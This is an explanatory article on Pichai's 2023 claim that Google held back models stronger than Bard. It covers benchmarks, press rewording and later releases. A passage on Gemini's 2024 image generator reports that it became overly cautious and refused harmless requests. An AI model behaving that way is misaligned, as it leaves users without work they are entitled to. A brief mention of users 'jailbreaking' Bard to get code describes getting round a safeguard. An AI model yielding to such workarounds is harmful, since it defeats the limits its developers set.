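# Sundar Pichai on 60 Minutes in April 2023: the claim that Google held back models stronger than Bard

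## How Google came to release Bard in March 2023

On 16 April 2023 the CBS program *60 Minutes* reported that Google was holding back more advanced versions of its chatbot, Bard, partly to give society time to get used to the technology. People usually attribute the statement to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, whom Scott Pelley interviewed for the episode (AIwire, *Sundar Pichai Interview Stokes Debate on True Capabilities of AI Chatbots*, 2023). The claim is contentious because Google had opened Bard to the public less than four weeks earlier, while hurrying to answer a competitor.

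### Language models, LaMDA and PaLM

Bard ran on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. Two Google vice presidents, Hsiao and Collins (2023), called such a model a "prediction engine" in *Try Bard and share your feedback*. It replies to a user's prompt one word at a time, choosing each word from those likely to come next. It does not always choose the most likely word, because its replies would then be rather dull.

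Nothing in that procedure checks whether a sentence is true, so false statements come out sounding as fluent and confident as correct ones. Engineers call these errors hallucinations. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), the paper describing Google's language model for conversation, gives an example from one of the researchers' own chats. Asked about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, the basic model replied that she had been an inspiration to the painter Miró. But Miró worked from 1918 to the late 1960s, and Gascoigne did not hold her first solo exhibitions until the early 1970s.

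The largest version of LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications) had 137 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and Google trained it on 1.56 trillion words of public dialogue and web text. The finished system drafted several candidate replies, discarded those that a safety filter scored badly, sent queries to a search tool to check factual claims, and ranked the remaining replies. In the Gascoigne case, the search turned up nothing about Miró, and the final reply instead mentioned her practice of Japanese flower arrangement.

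These additions helped, but known sources still supported only 73.2% of the replies that made claims about the outside world. Thoppilan and colleagues found that making the model larger improved the quality of its conversation but did little for safety. Safety improved when they trained the model further on replies that paid workers had labelled as safe or unsafe, though it remained well below the level the workers themselves reached. This matters to the claim about Bard because a company could have a stronger model and still have safety work to do before releasing it.

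Google had such a model by April 2022. In *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, Narang and Chowdhery (2022) announced a model with 540 billion parameters, nearly four times as many as the largest LaMDA. PaLM did better than earlier large models, including LaMDA, on 28 of 29 standard English-language tasks. It solved 58% of a set of grade-school math problems, compared with a previous best of 55% and an average of about 60% for children aged nine to twelve. It could also write and repair code.

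Hardly anyone outside Google could use either system that year. In August 2022 the company began letting people in the United States request access to LaMDA through an app called AI Test Kitchen, which it first opened to "small groups of users" (SiliconANGLE, 2022). Google announced PaLM with a paper and documentation of the model's risks, but no product that the public could try.

### Why Google waited

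The fullest account of Google's hesitation is a March 2023 Wall Street Journal article, which Fox Business ran as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. It begins with Daniel De Freitas, a Google engineer who started a chatbot as a side project. The chatbot was first named Meena and later became LaMDA. Some employees were nervous about it from early on, because Microsoft had to withdraw its own chatbot, Tay, in 2016 after users goaded it into expressing support for Adolf Hitler.

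De Freitas's team asked to release Meena at least in a limited form. Google's leadership refused, saying the program did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness, according to Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager on the project. De Freitas and a colleague, Noam Shazeer, then tried to get LaMDA into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used each month. The Assistant team ran experiments with it, but executives would not approve a public demonstration. Pichai personally asked the two researchers to stay but did not promise a release, and they left in late 2021 to found their own chatbot company.

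Google also considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its developer conference in May 2022, but dropped the plan after an engineer, Blake Lemoine, began to argue inside the company that the program was sentient. This account relies on the word of Lemoine, who gave it after Google had fired him. Much of the rest of the story comes from former employees whose project the company had blocked, or from people the Journal did not name. But Google's spokesman did not deny the refusals. He said that the chatbot had gone through many reviews, that the company had barred wider releases for various reasons over the years, and that a research prototype is far from a product people can safely use every day.

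Besides safety, executives worried about Google's reputation and its search advertising business, current and former employees told the Journal. Search advertising brought in most of the revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, which totaled nearly $283 billion in 2022. A chatbot that answers a question in a paragraph gives users less reason to click on ads or other links. It also takes visitors away from news sites and other publishers, many of which were already at odds with Google. Executives said internally that the company would have to introduce the technology without upsetting website owners, for instance by including links to sources.

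These motives are hard to separate because most of them favored delaying a release. An inaccurate chatbot would mislead users and damage the brand, and even an accurate one might damage the advertising business. In *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT* (2023), an episode of the New York Times podcast Hard Fork, the journalist Kevin Roose asked Pichai how much safety, as opposed to product work, explained why Bard had not come out in 2022. "It's tough to say," Pichai answered, and he went on to talk about the many factors that have to come together in a product.

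### ChatGPT and the "code red"

OpenAI, which Microsoft backed, released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it had a million users within about a week. Google had nothing comparable on the market. At a Google staff meeting in early December, one of the most popular questions was whether the company had missed an opportunity, given how long it had had LaMDA, according to a CNBC article that Newsio (2022) reposted.

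Pichai and Jeff Dean, the long-time head of Google's AI division, replied that Google had similar capabilities but more to lose, because billions of people use its search engine and trust the results. Dean said that the company faced much more "reputational risk" than a small startup, so it was moving "more conservatively". He did not think the technology was ready for a broad release. He said that a language model without a reliable answer will just make one up, such as that elephants lay the largest eggs. But he said Google wanted to get these models into real products, and Pichai told staff that the company had "a lot" planned for 2023.

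Later that month the New York Times reporters Grant and Metz wrote that Google's management had declared a "code red" in response to ChatGPT. Drawing on a memo and an audio recording, they reported that Pichai had redirected the work of numerous groups in a series of strategy meetings. Google moved staff from research, Trust and Safety, and other departments to help build and release AI products before a conference expected in May. It is unclear from the report whether the Trust and Safety employees went on checking products or now helped to make them.

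A second Times report, which the Deccan Herald carried in January 2023, named Pichai as the person who had declared the code red. According to the report, the company planned more than 20 new products that year, along with a version of its search engine with chatbot features. Pichai also turned to Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had stepped back from daily management more than three years before, according to Tabahriti's *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback*.

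Pichai denied part of this at the end of March, telling Hard Fork, "I did not issue a code red." He acknowledged that other people at Google had probably sent emails saying there was one, and confirmed that he had asked teams to "move with urgency" and had called the founders. His denial contradicts the January report about who used the phrase, but is largely consistent with the December report, which referred only to "management". Nobody in the interview disputed that Google had sped up. Pichai insisted that the speed had not come at the expense of checks. He described the faster approval route, which the Times had also reported, as a way to clear bottlenecks in a big company, and called the commitment to safety "unwavering".

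### The announcement of 6 February

Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. At first, only selected outsiders, whom Google called trusted testers, could use Bard. *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play* (Bove, 2023) reported on the day of the announcement that the public would get access "in the coming weeks".

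Pichai announced Bard in a blog post, *An important next step on our AI journey* (2023), which is the earliest public statement of why Bard ran on a small model. He wrote that Google was releasing Bard "initially with our lightweight model version of LaMDA". He explained that this "much smaller model" needed "significantly less computing power", so Google could "scale to more users" and get more feedback.

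In the post, Google said it chose the small model because it needed less computing power and could reach more people. Google did not cite caution or a need to give society time, or suggest that a larger model would have been too dangerous to release. It mentioned safety separately, saying it would combine the feedback with its own testing to make sure that Bard's replies met "a high bar for quality, safety and groundedness". By this account, a small model would help make Bard safer because many people could try it.

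In any case, cost was a plausible reason for using a lightweight model. In models such as LaMDA and PaLM, every parameter takes part in producing every word, so the computation needed for a reply is roughly proportional to the model's size. Google did not give the size of the lightweight version. Thoppilan and colleagues had trained an 8-billion-parameter LaMDA alongside the largest one, and if Bard used something similar, each word would have taken about one seventeenth of the computation of the full LaMDA and less than one sixtieth of PaLM's. Such differences matter for a company that, as The Decoder pointed out, might have to answer hundreds of millions of queries a day.

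A launch post is marketing, and a company may leave out some of its reasons. But this one closes with a section headed "Bold and responsible", in which Pichai recalls the AI principles that Google published in 2018 and promises to develop AI responsibly. If Google had chosen the small model out of caution, that would have been the natural place to say so, and Pichai did not.

A promotional video for the launch showed Bard making a factual error. Asked which discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope one could tell a nine-year-old about, Bard's suggestions included that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. The European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope had done that in 2004. Reuters was the first to report the mistake, on 8 February, shortly before Google was due to present its AI plans for search in Paris. Alphabet lost $100 billion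 in market value that day, and its shares fell by as much as 9% during trading, according to Coulter and Bensinger in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*.

Coulter and Bensinger blamed the loss on the Paris event as well as the telescope error. The event gave no details of how or when Bard's technology would reach the search engine, while Microsoft had shown a working product the day before. Fox Business noted that Microsoft's preview also contained factual errors. Still, Bard's error was the kind of confident falsehood that Dean had warned staff about two months earlier, and nobody had caught it in an advertisement that Google had prepared itself. A Google spokesperson said that the error showed the importance of rigorous testing. Fortune (2023) quoted some employees calling the announcement "rushed" and "botched".

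### The public opening in March

Google spent the following weeks lowering expectations. At a staff meeting around the start of March, the head of the Bard project described it as a collaborative AI service and "not search", according to Mollman's (2023) *Google's head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees*. The distinction mattered in practice because people expect a search engine to be right and may forgive a brainstorming aid for being wrong. In mid-March OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model than the one behind the original ChatGPT, which left Google further behind what the public could already use.

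On 21 March, after working to a reported 100-day deadline, Google opened Bard to people in the United States and the United Kingdom who signed up. In their post, Hsiao and Collins described the underlying model as "a lightweight and optimized version of LaMDA" and said that Google would update it with "newer, more capable models over time". They gave no reason for starting with the small model, neither repeating the earlier explanation about computing power nor citing caution. As in February, Google presented feedback from more people as the next critical step in improving Bard.

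Hsiao and Collins were open about Bard's faults. Their post included an example in which Bard recommended indoor plants but got the scientific name of one wrong, and they warned that such models can present false information confidently. Google capped the number of exchanges in a conversation, let users choose from several drafts of a reply, and added a "Google it" button so users could check an answer. It also displayed a notice that Bard was an experiment and would not always get things right.

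Bard got a lukewarm response. The Decoder reported that most users who compared it with OpenAI's products preferred OpenAI's. When Roose asked Pichai about the reception on Hard Fork ten days after the launch, Pichai said he was not surprised, because Google had released one of its smaller models and had wanted to be careful.

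## What Pichai said, word for word, and whether it was true

Pichai gave *60 Minutes* a similar account, which CBS broadcast on 16 April. But the sentence people remember from the interview comes from Pelley's narration, and Pichai's own answers were narrower.

### The exchange on *60 Minutes*

The full text is in CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*, a transcript that CBS edited to match the video. It puts a name before each line of the interview and leaves the narration unmarked. The passage about withheld models lasts 48 seconds, according to the time stamps in Rev's separate transcript, *Google's Developers on the Future of AI on 60 Minutes Transcript*.

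Pelley begins by asking, "Is Bard safe for society?" Pichai replies, "as an experiment in a limited way, I think so", and adds that everyone has to be responsible at each step. His answer is hedged and covers only Bard as Google had launched it.

Next, in narration, Pelley tells viewers that Pichai is "holding back for more testing, advanced versions of Bard", which by Pichai's account can "reason, plan, and connect to internet search". This is the famous sentence, and Rev labels its speaker "Narrator". The wording is Pelley's, but he presents it as a report of what Pichai told the program, so the substance may well come from a part of the interview that CBS cut.

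Pelley then asks Pichai whether Google is releasing Bard slowly "so that society can get used to it". Pichai answers, "That's one part of it." He adds that Google also wants feedback from users and wants to develop "more robust safety layers before we build, before we deploy more capable models". By safety layers he means the filters and other protections around a model.

Pelley's question introduced the idea that Google was going slowly for society's sake, and Pichai accepted it as one reason among several. He did not say in this exchange that a finished, stronger Bard existed. The "more capable models" could be ones that Google had yet to make, as the word "build" suggests. But he seems to correct himself with "deploy", and Rev's transcript omits "build".

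The narration may be unreliable on technical points. Just after this exchange, Pelley says that a Google program adapted to the language of Bangladesh, which it "was not trained to know". Google executive James Manyika then says only that the program could translate Bengali after very little prompting. According to AIwire, Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, objected that Google had most likely trained the program on Bengali.

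### The nearest words of his own

Pichai had made the central claim himself two weeks earlier, on the New York Times podcast Hard Fork of 31 March. He said there would be times "when we will hold back things" and gave Bard as an example: "We haven't hooked up Bard to our most capable models yet". He said Google planned to do so deliberately. This goes further than anything he told Pelley on camera, because it refers to models Google already had.

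He made the same point when Roose asked about Bard's reception. Pichai said Google had taken "a souped-up Civic" and put it in a race against more powerful cars. He was surprised at how well Bard did on many kinds of query. He said "We clearly have more capable models", and that it was important not to use one in Bard until Google was sure it could "handle it well".

These quotations come from a transcript that the venture fund Podium reposted on its blog. Two reports from the time support parts of it. The Decoder quotes the Civic comparison, and Thurrott's *Google Plans to Upgrade its Bard AI With “More Capable” Models* has the passage about more capable models in the same words. Neither repeats the line about not having hooked up Bard to the best models, so the repost is the only source for that exact phrase.

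In the same answer, Pichai promised that Google would soon stop holding back some of its stronger models. It would upgrade Bard to "some of our more capable PaLM models", perhaps by the time the episode came out, and users would see progress "over the course of next week". He expected Bard to improve at reasoning, coding and math. The Decoder reported that Jack Krawczyk, Bard's product manager, had already confirmed an update for math problems and multi-step language problems.

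CBS gives no date for the interview, so some of what Google was withholding when Pelley and Pichai spoke may have reached users before the broadcast on 16 April. But Pichai had said "some of" the PaLM models, so a first upgrade would still have left stronger ones unreleased.

### How the press reworded it

CBS itself soon mixed up the speakers in a companion article about Google's old motto, "Don't be evil". Slashdot's *How Google's 'Don't Be Evil' Motto Has Evolved For the AI Age* (2023) quotes the article at length. According to the article, Pichai was withholding "advanced models of Bard, in part, so society can get acclimated", and also to allow for further safety layers. That sentence combines Pelley's narration, Pelley's question and half of Pichai's answer, and attributes all of it to Pichai, while omitting his point about user feedback.

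A second companion piece, CBS News' *The AI revolution*, also attributes the narration to Pichai with "Pichai said". This time it lists testing, feedback and safety layers as the reasons, and omits society. It also adds an ability, describing the advanced versions as able to reason, plan and connect to search "on their own".

In a report that Jago News reposted, the Guardian wrote that Pichai also said Google was responsibly holding back more advanced versions for testing. It did not connect this with giving society time. It also wrote that he said the public version of Bard was safe, without including "I think so" or "experiment".

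Fox Business' *Google CEO sounds alarm on AI deepfake videos* quotes the questions and answers accurately but leaves out the narration. Its subheading has Pichai saying that Google is "intentionally limiting Bard AI's public capabilities", and the article gives the purpose as preventing misuse. Pichai did not say that in the exchange, although his wish for stronger safety layers comes close. In Entrepreneur's *'It Can Cause a Lot of Harm'*, Rella went further and wrote that Google "will be implementing limitations on Bard" to prevent harm from deepfakes. But the restriction was already in place, and Bard, a text chatbot, could not make fake videos. By 18 April, Fudzilla (2023) had reported that Pichai was withholding the models "because they might end up being evil".

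AIwire printed the exchange with the key line correctly marked "Narrator", but wrongly wrote in its summary that Pichai "mentions" a more powerful Bard in reserve.

### "No time to adapt"

Bloomberg's *Google CEO Warns Against Rush to Deploy AI Without Oversight* also quotes Pichai as saying that releasing such a technology when it is very powerful "gives society no time to adapt", which sounds like a direct statement of Google's motive. The line is not in the broadcast transcript and probably comes from other parts of the interview that CBS released. One CBS News web clip, *Google CEO shares his concerns about AI*, includes a question the broadcast left out, about what keeps Pichai up at night.

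Pichai was describing OpenAI's view, which he called "a reasonable perspective". He began with "One of the points they have made", and in Bloomberg's article "they" are the makers of ChatGPT. He had earlier credited OpenAI's leaders with the same argument on Hard Fork, when Roose asked whether they had been reckless to release ChatGPT when they did. Pichai did not think so, and said one of their reasons for releasing it sooner was to "give society a chance to understand, adapt".

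The argument assumes that people and institutions learn to live with a technology by using it and watching others use it, which takes time. If the first version is already very powerful, they have to learn while it can cause serious harm, whereas early mistakes with a weak version do less damage. A developer who accepts this should release weak systems early and stronger ones in steps, an approach called staged release.

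The argument therefore supports early release as much as restraint. It favors releasing ChatGPT in 2022 as well as starting Bard on a small model. It doesn't support keeping a system inside the company, as Google largely did with LaMDA until 2023, because the public cannot get used to something it has never seen. Google may have had other good reasons for that delay. Pichai himself argued for release in the broadcast, where he told Pelley it was good that some of these technologies "are getting out", so that people could "process what's happening".

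The argument is weaker as a reason for withholding PaLM in particular. GPT-4 was already available, so unless PaLM was stronger, keeping it out of Bard gave society little extra time to adjust.

Pichai was promising the PaLM upgrade only ten days after Bard opened to the public. That is long enough to find out what people ask a chatbot, which he said Google wanted to learn, and perhaps to adjust some filters, but hardly long enough for schools or courts to adapt. The timetable therefore also fits the reasons Pichai volunteered, feedback and safety layers, better than the one Pelley suggested, giving society time to get used to AI.

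### What Google had in April 2023

Some people doubted that Google had anything to hold back. One Slashdot commenter parodied its position as "We totally have something better, we just don't want to release it". Published test scores can partly resolve this doubt, but the conclusion depends on whether "better" means better than the public Bard or better than GPT-4.

The most useful evidence about Bard is a 2022 Google paper, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, which compares LaMDA and PaLM on the same problems. The researchers showed each model a few examples with step-by-step solutions, so that it would write out its own steps before answering. On grade-school math problems, the largest LaMDA got 14.3% right and the largest PaLM got 56.9%. PaLM also did better on the nine other sets of arithmetic and commonsense problems.

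These tests did not include Bard, and Google had prepared Bard's lightweight version of LaMDA further for conversation. But the smaller LaMDA models did even worse on the math problems, and the 8-billion-parameter model solved only 1.6%. It is very unlikely that Google's preparation closed such a wide gap, and Pichai's promise that PaLM would improve Bard's math and reasoning suggests it had not.

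The paper's math results are also evidence of reasoning, one of the abilities that Pelley listed. For planning, another of those abilities, the researchers used 120 exercises in turning a request into a sequence of robot actions. PaLM got 91.7% right and the largest LaMDA got 46.6%. Connecting to search, which Pelley also listed, did not require a stronger model. Google's LaMDA paper of early 2022 already described a system that sent queries to a search tool. Public Bard answered without searching the web, so Google had held back a feature that its older model could use.

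The most widely used test given to both Google's and OpenAI's models, and so the best known basis for comparing them, was MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. Random guessing scores 25%. In the results below, the testers showed each model five solved questions before each one it had to answer.

PaLM's score comes from *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022), another Google paper. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the scores for GPT-4 and for GPT-3.5, the generation of models behind the original ChatGPT. It also lists the best MMLU result from outside OpenAI, achieved by Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM that Google had trained further to follow instructions. The table adds math and programming scores from the same papers, with a dash where they give none.

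| Test | LaMDA (largest) | PaLM | Flan-PaLM | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | – | 69.3% | 75.2% | 70.0% | 86.4% |
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 14.3% | 56.9% | – | 57.1% | 92.0% |
| Python programming (HumanEval) | – | 26.2% | – | 48.1% | 67.0% |

By these figures, PaLM was about level with GPT-3.5 in general knowledge and math, and well behind it in programming. Flan-PaLM beat GPT-3.5 on MMLU by about five percentage points. Both were far behind GPT-4. Flan-PaLM got 24.8% of the MMLU questions wrong, nearly twice GPT-4's 13.6%.

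The comparison is inexact because each company tested its own models with its own prompts. OpenAI also acknowledges that it included part of the math test's practice set in GPT-4's training, which may inflate the 92%. That does not affect MMLU, where the eleven-point gap is too large to be explained by small differences in procedure.

A later result is more favorable to Google. Street, Siy and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, asked models true-or-false questions about what characters in short stories think, want and know about one another. They ran the Google models in February 2023, the month Google announced Bard. Flan-PaLM answered 84% correctly, PaLM 59%, and a 35-billion-parameter LaMDA 50%, by answering "true" every time. GPT-4 scored 89%, but its lead over Flan-PaLM was not statistically significant.

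So Google researchers could use a model that came close to GPT-4 on at least one kind of task, some weeks before the public got Bard. The result doesn't show much more than that, because the test had only 70 such statements, which Street and colleagues put to each model in four slightly different ways. They also used a LaMDA without the extra training that prepares a model for conversation, so its score is a poor guide to Bard.

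Pichai's statement to Hard Fork was therefore true in its plain sense. Google had more capable models than the one it gave the public and had described at least two of them in print. The published scores do not support the more impressive claim that Google was holding back a model stronger than GPT-4.

They cannot rule it out either, because companies do not publish every model they train, and Google may have had one in April 2023 that outscored Flan-PaLM. Pichai said that Google "will have even more capable models to plug in over time", which leaves open whether any of them existed yet. An "advanced version of Bard" would also have included filters, conversational training and perhaps search, none of which these tests measure. But Pichai said only that Google had better models than the one in Bard. He did not claim in either interview that any of them beat GPT-4.

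## What became of the withheld models, and what Google has said since

Google began putting the stronger technology into Bard before CBS broadcast the interview, and the public had most of it within a month. The later steps took longer, partly because Google had not yet built the models.

### From PaLM to Gemini

On 31 March 2023, the day of Pichai's Hard Fork episode, Krawczyk announced that Bard had improved at math and logic "by incorporating some of the advances we've developed in PaLM" (Android Central's *Bard gets a little smarter as Google adds some PaLM upgrades* reproduces the post). His wording does not make clear whether Google had replaced the model or only applied lessons from PaLM to the old one. Google listed the change again on 10 April in its first public log of Bard updates, which Android Police reprinted, and explained that Bard did not always get such problems right. The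 first improvement in reasoning had therefore been in public use for 16 days when Pelley told viewers that Google was holding back versions of Bard that could reason.

Google then allowed Bard to write code on 21 April. Bard could evidently write some code before that, but Willison (2023) noted in *Items tagged bard* that people could get it only by "jailbreaking" Bard, or wording requests to get around its restrictions. Willison thought the result was pretty good, but when asked to guard against a common attack on databases, Bard used a command that does not exist.

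Google took its largest step at its developer conference on 10 May, 24 days after the broadcast. Hsiao (2023) announced in *What's ahead for Bard* that the waitlist was ending and Bard was expanding to many more countries. Google also said in the post that it had "recently moved Bard to PaLM 2, a far more capable large language model", and credited PaLM 2 with Bard's new skills in math, reasoning and coding. If the coding feature depended on PaLM 2, Google had made the switch by 21 April, within five days of the broadcast.

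PaLM 2 was a new model that Google had designed to be cheaper to run than the 2022 PaLM. The PaLM 2 Technical Report argues, in a passage Willison quotes, that a smaller model of higher quality "reduces serving cost" and can reach more users. This supports Google's explanation in February 2023 that it had started Bard on a small model to save computing power. The technical report also covers tests for toxic language, bias and the repetition of training data. But it warns readers not to expect products built on PaLM 2 to perform exactly as the model did in the tests, so the results reveal little about the filters around Bard.

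In June, Krawczyk and Subramanya (2023) introduced "implicit code execution" in *Bard is getting better at logic and reasoning*. When a question called for calculation, Bard could write a short program, run it in the background and use the result in its answer. They described the technique as new, so Google was probably not withholding it in April.

Google had also said in May that it was working to connect Bard with its own apps and with outside services such as OpenTable and Khan Academy, the Manila Bulletin reported. In September, Google let Bard look things up in a user's Gmail, Docs and Drive, and in Maps and YouTube.

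Hsiao (2023) announced the next change of model on 6 December in *Bard gets its biggest upgrade yet with Gemini*. Gemini came in three sizes, and Google put the middle one, Gemini Pro, into Bard at once. It held back the largest, Gemini Ultra, until early 2024, saying it was still completing safety checks. These included red-teaming, in which outside testers try to make a model misbehave. Google also described assessments of the Gemini models' likely benefits and harms to society, but left the details to a later report.

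Ultra is the clearest case of Google doing what Pichai had described to Pelley, because the company named a stronger model, kept it from the public and gave safety as a reason. About two months later, on 8 February 2024, Google released Ultra, renamed the chatbot Gemini and charged $20 a month for the stronger model, according to AARP's *In the AI Arms Race, Google Bard Morphs Into Gemini*. Google wrote in *Bard becomes Gemini* that it had always meant the chatbot to offer people "direct access to our AI models", which is hard to square with Pichai's claim the year before that it was holding back stronger ones.

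| Date | Days from the broadcast | What the public got |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2023 | 16 before | Better math and logic, using advances from PaLM |
| 21 April 2023 | 5 after | Coding |
| 10 May 2023 | 24 after | Confirmation of PaLM 2; no waitlist; many more countries |
| 7 June 2023 | 52 after | Calculation by running code |
| 19 September 2023 | 156 after | Connections to Gmail, Maps and other Google services |
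| 6 December 2023 | 234 after | Gemini Pro |
| 8 February 2024 | 298 after | Gemini Ultra, for subscribers |

Pelley had named three withheld abilities: reasoning, planning and connecting to internet search. Google introduced reasoning in stages between March and June. It advertised better planning with Gemini Pro in December, nearly eight months after the broadcast, although PaLM had already done well on planning exercises in 2022.

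It is harder to say when Bard gained the ability to search. Pichai's February 2023 post announcing Bard said it drew on information from the web. Readers could easily take that to mean live searching, but it is also loosely true of any model trained on web pages. In April, 60 Minutes presented search as a future ability, though Google had seemed to promise it at the announcement.

Some of the technology that later improved Bard was not ready in April 2023. Google said in May that Gemini was still in training. When Google published results for Gemini Ultra in December, whether it beat GPT-4 depended on the testing method. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, Ultra scored 83.7% when shown five solved questions first, below GPT-4's 86.4%. With a more elaborate method that sampled 32 worked answers to each question, Ultra led by 90.0% to 87.3%. Eight months after the interview, Google's best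 published model was therefore only arguably ahead of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March.

### Whether the pace gave society time

Google announced PaLM 2 seven weeks after opening Bard to the public. That gave society little more time than Pichai's promise of a quick upgrade had suggested.

The wider opening in May also undercut the idea of a staged release. Google moved Bard to PaLM 2 before it lifted the waitlist and entered most of its new countries, so the people who gained access then could try the stronger model from the start.

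At the May conference, Hsiao said Google had launched Bard on a lightweight model "to get feedback and iterate", and that the team had since worked to make rapid improvements and "launch them quickly" (VentureBeat). She did not mention society in this explanation. Pichai had also cited feedback as a reason when he spoke to Pelley.

### The image generator

Pichai had also told Pelley that Google wanted stronger safety layers before it deployed more capable models. An early test came in February 2024, when Google added image generation to the chatbot. Google reviewers had reportedly asked for more time before that launch.

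Within three weeks, users were sharing historically inaccurate pictures. Requests for German soldiers of 1943, for instance, produced images of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Google paused the generation of images of people on 22 February.

Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president responsible, explained the next day that two things had gone wrong. Google had tuned the generator to show a range of people for requests such as a picture of a footballer, but had not accounted for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

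A protection that Google had built before launch caused the failure. Google had not tested it enough to find out how it behaved on ordinary historical requests. In March 2024, Google co-founder Sergey Brin also blamed a lack of thorough testing. Pichai told staff that the results were unacceptable and promised changes to the way Google launched products. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, hoped to restore the feature within a few weeks. Google did not restore it until late August, and at first only for paying users.

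### The safety documents for Gemini 2.5 Pro

By 2025 Google had a written policy on dangerous abilities, the Frontier Safety Framework, which it describes as a set of protocols for severe risks, built around thresholds called "Critical Capability Levels". A model reaches one when, without further protection, it could give serious help with something like a major cyberattack. The policy commits Google to testing for such abilities, but outsiders can judge the tests only if Google publishes them.

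On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the usual model card, a document that describes a model's tests and limits. Within days anyone could use the model for free. A short model card followed in mid-April, and the full technical report, Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), is dated 17 June, twelve weeks after the release. Critics said Google had broken a promise that it and other AI companies made at an international summit in Seoul in 2024 to be open about how they assess the risks of their most advanced models. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter making the same accusation.

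Google answered that the March version was an experimental release to gather feedback, and that it would publish documentation when the model became generally available. It also said it had tested the model for safety before release, and later said it was meeting its public commitments. Late documentation does not prove that the tests were missing or poor. But a model that anyone can open in a browser poses the same risks whether or not the company labels it experimental, and outside scrutiny would be most useful in the first weeks after release.

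Google had also called Bard an experiment. Bard used a weak model, and Pichai presented that weakness as part of the company's caution. In 2025 Google gave the same label to a system that its technical report calls "our most capable model yet".

### Pichai at Dreamforce

Pichai returned to the subject in October 2025 at Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference. He credited OpenAI with releasing a chatbot first. He said Google had its own chatbot when ChatGPT appeared, but it "still had a lot of issues" and had not reached a level that people would have accepted from Google. He suggested that Google might otherwise have launched it a few months later. The reputational risk was greater for Google because people already trusted its search engine.

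This account and the one he gave Pelley can both be true, because they concern different decisions. At Dreamforce, Pichai was explaining why Google had no public chatbot in November 2022, while in April 2023 he was explaining why Bard ran on a small model.

Pichai's account at Dreamforce closely matches what he and Dean told staff in December 2022, that Google had more to lose than a startup. It is also consistent with former employees' accounts of refused launches. It omits the reason the press made famous, giving society time. Pichai had his own reasons to tell a tidy story three years later, and Google had largely caught up by then, which made the old problems easier to admit. Still, because it matches private remarks from 2022, his account is more credible than one that first appeared in 2025.

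At Stanford in December 2025, Brin said Google had invested too little in the technology and had been too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things. He presented the delay as a mistake, whereas Pichai had described Google's restraint as responsible in 2023.

### Withheld models in late 2026

Google now withholds its strongest models more openly and for a more specific reason. On 30 September 2026 it announced Gemini 4 Argon but gave access only to vetted cybersecurity experts, to keep hackers from misusing it, according to an AFP story in Hürriyet Daily News, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. The US government also got early access. Google's chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, wrote that releasing such abilities safely "requires a phased approach". Google released the model more widely on 13 October, and this time it published its safety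 account, Dragan and Popa's (2026) *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, on the same day. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of human control, and includes testing by outside organizations.

Google also restricted access at first to its next model, Gemini 4 Carbon. When it announced Carbon on 28 October, it promised a broad release "as soon as possible" after collecting feedback and improving the guardrails (Franzen, 2026, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*). Carbon was then first in an independent ranking by Artificial Analysis, with 59 points to Argon's 50, so Google was holding back a model that led its published rivals. The 2023 test scores do not show that it did so then. On 10 November, Google opened Carbon to businesses, paying developers and subscribers to a plan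 that starts at $100 a month (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*). Both models spent 13 days in restricted use, which is enough time to repair guardrails but gave society even less time to adjust than Bard's users had in 2023.

Google also has versions that it uses only internally. In December 2026, its researchers proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory from 1984, with a team of AI agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4 (Radar Digital, *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture*, 2026). The gap may be wider at its competitors. More than two dozen people told Mills (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. According to the article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, many employees doubt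 that the companies can release these models safely, and some favor using them only internally. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because the company is also responsible for how it uses its own models.
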